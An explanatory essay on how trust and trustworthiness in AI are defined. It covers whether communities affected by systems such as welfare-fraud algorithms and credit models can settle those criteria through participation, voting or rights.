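# Community Participation and User Trust Research in Defining Trustworthy AI

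## Trust, trustworthiness and participation

Governments, standards bodies and companies call an AI system trustworthy when it meets criteria such as reliability, fairness and transparency. Specialists normally choose those criteria. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two major academic conferences on AI ethics. It found that the research often put technical precision ahead of social and ethical considerations, and that the meaning of trustworthiness depended on "those with the power to define it". Community participation is an attempt to spread that power. Development teams ask the people who use a system or are affected by it what it would have to do to deserve their trust, and use the answers to change the system. User trust research, a related field, studies when and why people trust a technology and whether they are right to.

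### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something despite the risk that it will fail or harm them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust requires both conditions, so someone who could check every output of a system, or who had nothing to lose if it failed, would not need to trust it.

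*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about trust in colleagues and managers rather than machines. It defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This makes trust closer to an intention than an attitude. A patient may have a favourable attitude toward a diagnostic program and still decline to act on its output because a mistake could be fatal.

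Neither definition treats trust as a behaviour. Acting on a system's advice, for example, is reliance, and people can trust without relying or rely without trusting. Lee and See note that operators who trust an automatic controller may still leave it off because they have no time to engage it. Mayer and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm. Researchers therefore measure attitudes and reliance separately.

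Earlier theories listed as many as ten factors to explain why one party trusts another. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an employee may deserve trust with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently puts profit above everything else lacks integrity to someone who rejects that principle.

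Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee considering a possible mentor to show why no single quality is enough. A mentor of known integrity may lack the knowledge to help. An honest and able mentor may have no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind but incompetent mentor could damage the employee's career. Each quality is a matter of degree, as is trustworthiness itself. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

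Ability, integrity and benevolence fit people better than software. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, call it "oddly anthropomorphic" to ascribe them to machines. In Lee and See's version for automation, ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it and whether people use it as the designers intended. To judge purpose, a person therefore has to form a view of the designers and of whoever put the system to use.

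In the model of Mayer and colleagues, trust comes from the truster's perception of these qualities, and that perception can be wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues note that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute and for someone's perception of it. To keep the two separate, "trustworthiness" here means the qualities of a system, and of the organisation behind it, that make trust in it deserved, while "perceived trustworthiness" means how trustworthy a person judges the system to be. Trust is the willingness to rely on the system, which may follow from that judgment.

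Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, and they cite examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the potential benefit. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs the task in question. It also needs to be specific. Someone who trusts a translation program equally in every language, when it handles some far better than others, has poorly calibrated trust even if their average level of trust is about right.

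It follows that more trust is not always better. A developer who persuades people to trust a faulty system has made their position worse.

### The institution behind the system

Most people cannot inspect a system's performance or its algorithms, so they base their trust on other things. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust without having met them because of the education and regulation that govern the profession.

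Knowles and Richards apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that members of the public are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it. People often do not know when they have encountered AI, and could not assess every system if they did. They can instead trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", Knowles and Richards' term for the wider ecosystem of rules, and of resources for enforcing them, that constrains the organisations making and deploying AI. On this account, explaining an algorithm to the public does little to build trust. Trust depends more on visible enforcement, including documentation that outside auditors can check and sanctions for those who break the rules.

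The argument is theoretical, and it probably goes too far for people who deal with a system directly. A claimant whose benefit payment stops has a grievance against a particular department, not against AI regulation. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, allow for such cases by distinguishing trust in the technology, trust in the organisation that develops or deploys it, and trust in surrounding structures such as law. They cite evidence that people who lose trust in an algorithm also lose trust in the organisation behind it. Each kind of trust can therefore affect the others, but none can substitute for another. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes toward AI, makes the same point about trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators. If a survey asks only "Do you trust AI?", researchers cannot tell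 which kind of trust the answers refer to.

### Users and affected communities

It also matters who is doing the trusting. From April to August 2023, the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that helped municipal employees decide whether an application for welfare benefits needed further investigation, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects. The employees were users, people who operate an AI system or ask it for something. The applicants did not operate Smart Check, but it could affect which of them were investigated. This made them an affected community, a group whose lives a system changes whether or not its members use it. The wider term "stakeholder" covers both groups, the city, and anyone else with an interest in the system.

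Knowles and colleagues call people in the applicants' position subjects, and observe that people are typically subjects of public-sector AI rather than its users. Subjects generally cannot put a tool aside as users often can. They are likely to care less about how the system works than about why it produced a decision about them, and they may struggle to contest that decision. Knowles and colleagues also identify controllers: the developers, buyers, auditors and regulators who determine a system's characteristics by applying formal criteria of trustworthiness. These criteria may differ from those that users or subjects would apply. For instance, statistical measures of fairness do not always match lay ideas of it.

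A caseworker using a model like Smart Check might be satisfied if its flags seldom led to a wasted investigation. An applicant would want to know how often it flagged honest people and how quickly they could clear their names. A team that interviewed only caseworkers could easily miss the applicant's concerns.

Amsterdam sought advice on Smart Check from its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, but this was not enough to make the system trustworthy. In the pilot, city officials found that it was still not "fair and effective", according to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* that the Pulitzer Center republished. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *Researchworthiness*, lists the tool as out of use since September 2023.

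The same division of roles exists in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department had told the public staff will make all decisions. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) includes the department's answer from a month earlier, which states that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Officials therefore distinguish checking a claim's accuracy from investigating fraud, but claimants would need to be asked whether that distinction means much to a person under review.

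### What counts as participation

Participatory AI is AI work in which people outside the development team can influence decisions about the system. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 such projects, includes a project only if public documents show a mechanism by which affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners can influence decisions. It excludes user testing without such influence.

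*Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (Magana Arango and Shilton) traces participatory design, which is older than its use in AI, to Scandinavia in the early 1970s. Trade unions, often together with researchers, wanted workers to have a say over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Designers and workers made prototypes together, drawing on workers' knowledge of the job that conventional design overlooked. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a corporate version that spread in the United States in the 1970s and 80s, in which large companies involved end users in designing office technology to improve quality and save time and money. Consumers got better products, but participants did not necessarily benefit and were unlikely to gain any power.

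Birhane and colleagues write that AI research largely missed those earlier waves, and that when researchers did turn to non-experts, it was often for their labour. The team that built ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images for training and testing image recognition, used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to filter and validate the images. Workers can shape a dataset in this way without having any say in what it is for.

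Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the best-known scale of influence, comes from American city planning. It draws on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and ranks participation by how far citizens can determine the result. The lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation", in which officials set out to educate or cure the people who attend. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, where citizens negotiate with officials, and increases with delegated power and then citizen control. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on Smart Check, but if the city alone made the decision, the council stood no higher than placation.

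Arnstein called consultation on its own a "sham" because nothing obliges officials to take account of what they hear. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. A survey about an AI system has the same weakness if it never mentions the option of not building it.

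Consultation could still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, because neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs.

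Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has a shorter scale made for AI, which the OECD's *Participatory AI Framework* page sets out:

- **Consultation** takes place outside the core development process, with no guarantee that it will affect the design.
- **Contribution** limits people to a task at one stage, such as labelling data.
- **Collaboration** involves them at several stages, or lets them question the model and shape the features it uses.
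- **Co-design** involves them throughout and also outside the technical work, in discussion of their needs and values and of the problem itself.

Nesta's grades describe how involved people are in the work, while Arnstein's rungs describe who holds power, so a company could run a thorough co-design process and still keep a veto over every result. Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation presents a project as participatory but the participants had no real influence.

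### Stages at which people can take part

Timing also limits influence, because by the time a model is ready for testing, somebody has already decided what problem it should solve and which data should represent that problem. Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 projects and matched their methods to the steps of building an AI system. The table follows their stages and examples, with oversight after release added from Mushkani's atlas.

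| Stage | What people can help decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem and requirements | Whether a task needs AI, and for what purpose | Indigenous participants contributed stories to guide a project on Indigenous AI |
| Choosing indicators and data | What information the model should use | Role-play helped people from different disciplines share expertise in a legal discovery project |
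| Collecting and labelling data | What to include and how to classify it | A data-donation project encouraged people to supply data |
| Selecting, training and improving the model | What the model should optimise, and which errors to correct | Clinicians checked a model against known sepsis cases, and their feedback guided its tuning |
| Designing the interface | How to present outputs | Nurses helped design the interface of the sepsis tool |
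| Auditing | Which outputs are unacceptable | Participants at the 2023 Defcon security conference tried to make language models produce errors |
| Adoption and use | Whether and on what terms to use the system | Wikipedia communities worked with engineers to tailor automated moderation |
| Oversight after release | How to challenge decisions and change the system | Oversight boards, complaint channels and appeals |

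Large language models add another stage, writing the prompts that steer them, where Magana Arango and Shilton found a gap in organised participation. Mushkani found participation most often in problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often in model development or training. The atlas includes the 95 projects from the earlier review and relies mainly on English and German web sources, so it describes the projects that are easiest to find.

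Magana Arango and Shilton argue that participation can affect trust and trustworthiness in different ways. People who help choose training data learn why the developers use it, which gives them better grounds for trusting or distrusting the system. The developers learn which data suit the setting and can build a more trustworthy system. However, Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven", and they expect the trust that participants gain to reach the wider public only indirectly. For example, a benefits applicant who never attended a workshop gains from it only if the workshop changed the system or the way officials use it.

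## Whether the people affected can settle what trustworthy means

When people say what would make an AI system trustworthy, their answers could be evidence about what trustworthy means, or they could settle it. In the first case, the answers are like a witness's testimony, which helps a court discover whether a defendant is guilty but does not make the defendant guilty. In the second, they are like votes for a mayor, which decide who the mayor is. A development team that treats the answers as evidence may set them aside when it has better evidence, but if the answers settle the question, the team has no right to do so, however good its evidence.

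Philosophers have defended both views, along with a third that splits the question in two. An invented case helps to compare them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a credit-scoring model that is more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a bank uses such a model, and 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, 9,000 from an ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority. The bank could switch to a model that makes more mistakes overall but spreads them evenly.

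| | Majority applicants wrongly refused | Minority applicants wrongly refused | All applicants wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 180 (2%) | 300 (30%) | 480 (4.8%) |
| Alternative model | 540 (6%) | 60 (6%) | 600 (6%) |

The bank publishes these figures and asks the applicants whether the current model is trustworthy. Every minority applicant says no and four-fifths of the majority applicants say yes, so 72% of all applicants say it is trustworthy.

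### Opinion as evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on auditing, treats trustworthiness as a fact about whoever receives the trust. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust benefits the person who places it only if it goes to someone honest, competent, reliable and suitably motivated in the matter at hand.
2. Whether someone has those qualities does not depend on what other people think.
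3. Other people's opinions can therefore be evidence of trustworthiness at most, and they are often poor evidence.

O'Neill gives examples of many people misjudging whom or what to trust. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents in Britain and Germany distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles. O'Neill also rejects the claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

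Polls are also weak evidence because they measure general attitudes, which may not fit a particular case. In a British poll from 2007, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. A patient who knows that a particular doctor has given poor care still has good reason to distrust that doctor. On this view, a team should ask people what they have seen a system do, rather than how much they trust it. They may well have seen failings that nobody else has, because untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide them.

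Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Someone who trusts a model for its polished interface would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much, so their approval is not evidence of how well the model works.

Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, explains trustworthiness by self-interest. I trust you because I think you value our relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. According to the philosophical essay *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Hardin holds that to trust people is to believe they are trustworthy, so trusting the untrustworthy is always a mistake, as any false belief is. The bank has a commercial reason to look after the 9,000 majority applicants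 and a weaker one to look after the other 1,000. By Hardin's standard, it could be trustworthy toward the first group and untrustworthy toward the second, and a vote would not change that.

If opinion is only evidence, the 72% result shows little about how the bank treats the minority, because most of the voters have no experience of that treatment. The table of error rates is far better evidence. But the voters had seen the table, and they disagreed about whether such a model deserves trust. More facts about the bank would not resolve that disagreement. Somebody has to decide which measures of fairness matter because, as Jacovi and colleagues note, each formal measure captures a different aspect of fairness and no system can satisfy them all.

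A defender of this view could answer that there is also a moral fact about which measure is right, and that a large crowd is more likely to find it than a few specialists. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "wise crowd" justification and points out that it needs a standard of better results that does not come from the crowd. Otherwise the claim is only that the crowd does well by its own standard. But anyone who has an independent standard has already taken a position on the question the crowd was supposed to answer.

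### Authority from a fair procedure

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for principles for AI that people with different values could all accept as fair, and for a fair way of choosing them, instead of searching for the correct moral standard. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that sensible people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Someone who had found the true moral theory probably still could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and could become a form of domination. Gabriel is writing about the principles that should govern AI in general, but the argument applies equally to criteria of trustworthiness.

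Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics sets a stricter condition. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. On either view, the participants' agreement, or the fairness of the process, gives the criterion its authority, so participants do more than report a criterion that was already correct.

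Different procedures give different answers in the bank case. A majority vote would keep the current model. Gabriel sees merits in voting because it treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. Habermas's condition probably rules out the current model, because it is hard to see what argument could persuade minority applicants to accept a 30% error rate when the majority's is 2%. The condition might also rule out the alternative, if majority applicants would not agree to triple their own risk.

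Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. An applicant behind the veil has a 4.8% chance of a wrongful refusal under the current model and a 6% chance under the alternative. Someone who wanted only the best odds would choose the current model, but it exposes one applicant in ten to a 30% risk, so someone who wanted to avoid the worst position would choose the alternative. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might favour the worst off. If they would, the thought experiment supports the alternative model, but this conclusion depends on an assumption about how people weigh risk that critics of Rawls have long disputed.

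Gabriel does not think that agreement justifies everything. Where an oppressive practice has "widespread support within a given society", Gabriel would still allow constraints on technology.

### Trusted by whom, and for what

Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something the first person values. If trust always has this form, the question of whether a person is trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies who is trusting them and with what.

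Jacovi and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that all trust in AI is trust that a "contract" will hold, meaning any behaviour a person counts on, written down or not. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. In credit scoring, a loan officer counts on the model to identify people who will default. An applicant counts on it not to refuse a deserved loan or raise the interest rate without good reason. The same model can keep one of these contracts and break the other.

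The people affected say what they are counting on, and specialists test whether the system delivers it. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes a possible process in which a person defines a contract, collects evidence about the model's behaviour and estimates how likely the model is to keep the contract. Testing matters because people can believe that a system will keep a contract when it will not, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out.

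This explains what was wrong with the vote on the bank's model. The applicants all answered the same question, but each was judging whether the model would treat people like them properly. Majority applicants could say what they themselves were counting on, but they had no standing to declare that the minority's contract was being kept. The current model is trustworthy to most of the 9,000 majority applicants but not to the 1,000 minority applicants.

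However, the bank still has to choose a model. If majority applicants count on an error rate of 2% and minority applicants count on equal treatment, neither available model satisfies both contracts, and the idea of a contract doesn't settle which one the bank should break. Some contracts also deserve no protection. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* observes that trustworthiness can serve bad ends as easily as good ones, as with a burglar's dependable lookout. And the word "contract" implies a choice that many people never had. Jacovi and colleagues say that applicants face the question of trust "if they have a choice" about using the model, but people claiming benefits usually have no such choice.

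*From Trust to Trustworthiness* proposes that trustworthy people are competent and respond directly to the fact that someone is counting on them. Only beings who can understand that others depend on them can do this, so the account applies to the bank's managers and not to the model. Managers cannot respond to what applicants are counting on unless they find out what it is. Listening to people is therefore part of what makes an organisation trustworthy, which is a role for consultation that the comparison with testimony leaves out.

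The three accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. People affected by a system have the best claim to say what they stand to lose and what they need from it, but they can be wrong about whether it meets those needs, which is a question of fact. When the needs of different groups conflict, only a procedure can settle the matter without one side imposing its view.

### A minimum that no vote can lower

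One way to address the problem of the harmful majority is to limit what a procedure may decide. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation". If minority applicants have a right not to face discrimination and the current model violates it, the bank may not use that model, whether 72% or 99% of applicants approve. The applicants could still vote on anything that doesn't violate such rights, such as how much explanation the bank owes people it refuses.

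The reply is persuasive, but someone has to say what the minimum contains. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as protection from violence, have wide support but settle few design questions. Positive rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine also developed mainly to govern how states treat individuals, so its application to a private bank's software is uncertain. Even people who agree that discrimination is wrong may disagree about whether a gap in error rates of 3 or 28 percentage points counts as discrimination.

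Courts often decide such questions. But Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that when statutes and precedents support more than one answer, judges choose by appealing to considerations such as justice and policy. Their own values can therefore affect what the minimum requires. Beltoft and colleagues propose a constitution for national AI models that citizens would help write and revise. They treat commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start, which protects minorities from being outvoted but also means that someone has decided in advance which commitments to include.

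A majority that sets the minimum can set it low enough to permit whatever it wants, but if judges or specialists set it, a small group again decides what everyone else must accept. Today's experts may also be wrong, since, as Gabriel points out, people in the past found many serious injustices acceptable.

Separating the two decisions is probably the best available answer. If a different body sets the minimum before anyone knows which system is at issue, the majority cannot tailor it to the case. If the people it protects can challenge it, they can expose its gaps. Neither measure makes the minimum neutral, but together they make it harder for any one group to control.

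### Why no way of counting views is neutral

Even above the minimum, a team that wants to follow people's views has to decide how to find and combine them. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines proposals to build AI that acts on society's aggregate ethical views, and argues that no single aggregate view exists for a system to discover. The result depends on three choices that the designers have to make before the process begins.

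**Standing** is the question of whose views count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. They gain from speed, while everyone else bears the extra pollution. One study found that the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on their programming, a large difference across a global fleet. Giving standing to "everyone" still requires deciding whom to include, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and future generations cannot take part. In the bank's case, the vote included only people who had applied, which left out anyone who did not apply because they expected a refusal.

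**Measurement** is the question of how to find out what those people think. Different methods produce different answers from the same person because people do not have one consistent set of values. For example, someone who cares about the environment may also drive fast. A car that learned from this person's driving would speed, while one that learned from their answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from minus 6%, at which future benefits matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which future benefits do not matter at all. Much of the variation seemed to come from the methods used.

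Some theorists propose measuring what people would want after careful reflection. This adds choices, such as whether people should reflect alone or in a group. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views, and gives the example of a philosopher who reasoned carefully and concluded that humanity should die out.

**Aggregation** is the question of how to combine the answers. Suppose that claimants, caseworkers and auditors have one vote each on which criterion a welfare system should put first:

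| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Accuracy | Privacy | Explanation |
| Caseworkers | Privacy | Explanation | Accuracy |
| Auditors | Explanation | Accuracy | Privacy |

Suppose two of three people prefer accuracy to privacy, two prefer privacy to explanation, and two prefer explanation to accuracy. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. If the group first votes between accuracy and privacy, accuracy wins and then loses to explanation. If it first votes between privacy and explanation, privacy wins and then loses to accuracy.

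Asking how strongly people feel could break the tie, but a team would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. Baum imagines one person who would forbid heavy pollution absolutely and another who would forbid any limit on how people drive. Counting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem either, because it can let a majority override everyone else. Counting people unequally can give a small group too much influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever interacted with it, and a vocal minority of Twitter users soon taught it to post obscenities.

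People can also manipulate the views that go into the process. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that they might try to change the make-up of society through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide.

Baum concludes that the case for following society's views is weak and that designers might do as well to choose an ethical view themselves. The second claim is weaker than the first, because designers who consult nobody have also made a choice about standing. As Baum notes, they have given it only to themselves. Baum also accepts that consultation can reduce how far designers impose their own views. Still, it follows from Baum's argument that "the community decided" is never a complete justification, because a team also has to defend whom it asked, how it asked them and how it counted the answers.

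### Who authorises the first procedure

Participants cannot make all of these choices themselves, because someone else must first select the people who will decide how participants are selected. As a historical example, Baum notes that women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Beltoft and colleagues call this difficulty the bootstrapping problem. They credit the political theorist Jon Elster with describing it in the making of national constitutions, where the authority that would make the founding legitimate cannot exist until the founding has taken place.

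One option is to rely on the authority of an existing institution. When a city council sets up a citizens' panel, it acts on a mandate from voters. Beltoft and colleagues argue that publicly run national AI programmes have a democratic legitimacy that commercial developers cannot claim. But a citizens' panel also inherits the council's blind spots, and people with little influence over the council may have just as little over the panel's design.

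A procedure might also earn its authority later. Few people now object to women's suffrage on the grounds that only men voted for it, and women have since been able to judge the result. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect start if people the founders left out can later join and change the rules. Approval from the original participants would be much weaker evidence, because the designers chose them.

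Beltoft and colleagues think participation still has a point despite this problem. They ask designers to be honest about who is designing the procedure, what authority they have and how they are held accountable. Honesty alone would not have helped the minority applicants at the bank, who could answer only the question the bank had asked. They would have had a better chance if they could have put the alternative model on the ballot or required a majority in each group, though someone at the bank would still have had to give them that power.

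## Which values count in definitions of trustworthy AI

Teams that ask people what would make a system trustworthy usually already have a list of criteria from a government, a standards body or their own company. The best-known lists have a lot in common, and the larger differences are over priorities. Researchers concentrate on some of the listed values and neglect others, and members of the public would rank the values differently than researchers do.

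### The official lists

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, with seven requirements. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics and is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped produce a vocabulary of trustworthiness in 2022, which defines terms but sets no requirements. The table groups the entries by the concern they address.

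| Concern | EU expert group, 2019 | NIST, 2023 | ISO vocabulary, 2022 (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness |
| Could it cause harm or be attacked? | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Safety, security, resilience |
| Can people control it? | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry | Controllability |
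| Can people see what it does? | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Who answers for it? | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Does it protect personal data? | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Does it treat people fairly? | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | No separate entry |
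| What does it do to society and nature? | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry | Partly, in the definition of safety |

All three lists cover accuracy, and none includes efficiency. Only the European list has a separate entry for society and the environment. It also counts stakeholder participation as part of fairness, so a developer who consults nobody falls short of one of its seven requirements.

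The ISO vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified. By that definition, a team that has never found out what stakeholders expect cannot show that its system is trustworthy, however well it scores on tests. Technical terms also leave room for judgment. ISO's definition of accuracy, which NIST quotes, is closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so someone has to decide what to accept as the true outcome before calculating the model's accuracy.

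NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. But an accurate system that nobody can understand is also undesirable, and so is a secure system that treats people unfairly. Removing harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities or poor internet access.

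The characteristics can also conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. NIST notes that analysis can identify such a trade-off but not determine how to resolve it. It asks organisations to resolve the trade-off openly and with reasons they can defend, but does not specify whose reasons should count.

The European requirements have not changed since 2019, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats them in its preamble as non-binding principles. NIST (2026) is revising the American list. In December 2026 it released a draft of version 2.0 and invited public comment, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The new version is called the SI Risk Management Framework, after "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

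### What trustworthiness research sets out to achieve

Mehrotra and colleagues examined which of these values researchers pursue. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, for papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and found 235. They excluded literature reviews and papers that only called for trustworthy AI, and kept 43 that helped to explain, measure or model trustworthiness.

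They then recorded each paper's intended values, meaning the principles and benefits that the work aimed to promote. Most papers had more than one.

| Intended value | Papers, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 26 |
| Fairness | 19 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Privacy | 8 |
| Security | 5 |
| Human oversight | 5 |

Social justice, environmental sustainability and the preservation of cultures received little attention. Safety also received little, although all the official lists include it. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the papers with the ISO vocabulary and found safety in only three of them. They ask whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without studying its safety.

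These counts partly reflect where the reviewers looked. About two-thirds of the papers in the initial search came from FAccT, a conference named after fairness, accountability, and transparency, the three values that head the table. Researchers who work on safety often publish elsewhere and may not use the word "trustworthiness". The review is therefore better evidence about what AI ethics researchers mean by trustworthiness than about AI research as a whole. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest extending it to the large technical conferences.

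Mehrotra and colleagues searched 43 papers for verification, which is objective evidence that a system has the qualities claimed for it, and validation, which is similar evidence from real-world use. They found no explicit attempt at either in 34 of the papers, though some of these were theoretical and had no system to test. The other nine all worked in controlled settings, and five of them relied on surveys, which measure perceived trustworthiness. The field has produced many more statements of what trustworthy AI should be than demonstrations that a particular system qualifies.

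### Intended, embodied and realised values

Mehrotra and colleagues use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between intended, embodied and realised values to describe how a stated value can differ from its effect. Intended values are those the designers hope to serve. Embodied values are those they have built in, so that the system promotes them when people use it properly. Realised values are those that people experience in practice.

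Suppose a city builds a tool that flags benefit claims for review, and its designers want every flagged claimant to learn the reason. Transparency is then an intended value. The tool lists the three facts that most influenced each flag and comes with instructions for caseworkers to pass them on. If tests show that the facts are correct and that claimants understand them, the tool embodies transparency. But after the launch, caseworkers with long queues send everyone a standard letter that gives no reasons. Claimants don't learn why their claims were flagged, so the value is not realised.

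The remedy depends on where the failure occurred. In this case the design is sound, so the city has to change how its staff work. If the three facts had little to do with the model's decision, the tool would not embody transparency, and more conscientious caseworkers would only pass on false explanations. The designers would have to rebuild the part that produces them. If the explanations worked as planned but revealed a former partner's income to the claimant, a harm nobody had considered, the city would have to add privacy to the values it intends to serve.

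Mehrotra and colleagues complain that researchers often attribute such gaps to design flaws or unintended consequences without asking what caused them. In the example, caseworkers might have skipped the explanations because the city had cut the number of caseworkers, which no change to the software would fix.

The framework has a weakness from the claimants' point of view. An embodied value has to be intentional, so a harm that nobody intended does not count as part of what the system embodies, even if it happens every week. Claimants may not care about that distinction, since they experience only what is realised. That experience also lets them tell a team things that are missing from its design documents, such as what the letters actually contained.

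### What machine-learning research rewards

Papers on trustworthiness are a small part of the research behind AI systems. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the most influential technical work, using the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property presented as desirable.

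Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new data or tasks in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About two-thirds did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention potential harms of the work.

Birhane and colleagues argue that the leading values only look neutral. The papers they analysed usually measured performance as the average correctness of individual predictions, weighting each prediction equally. In the earlier bank example, that method would favour the current model, because the average doesn't show how often the model wrongly refuses minority applicants.

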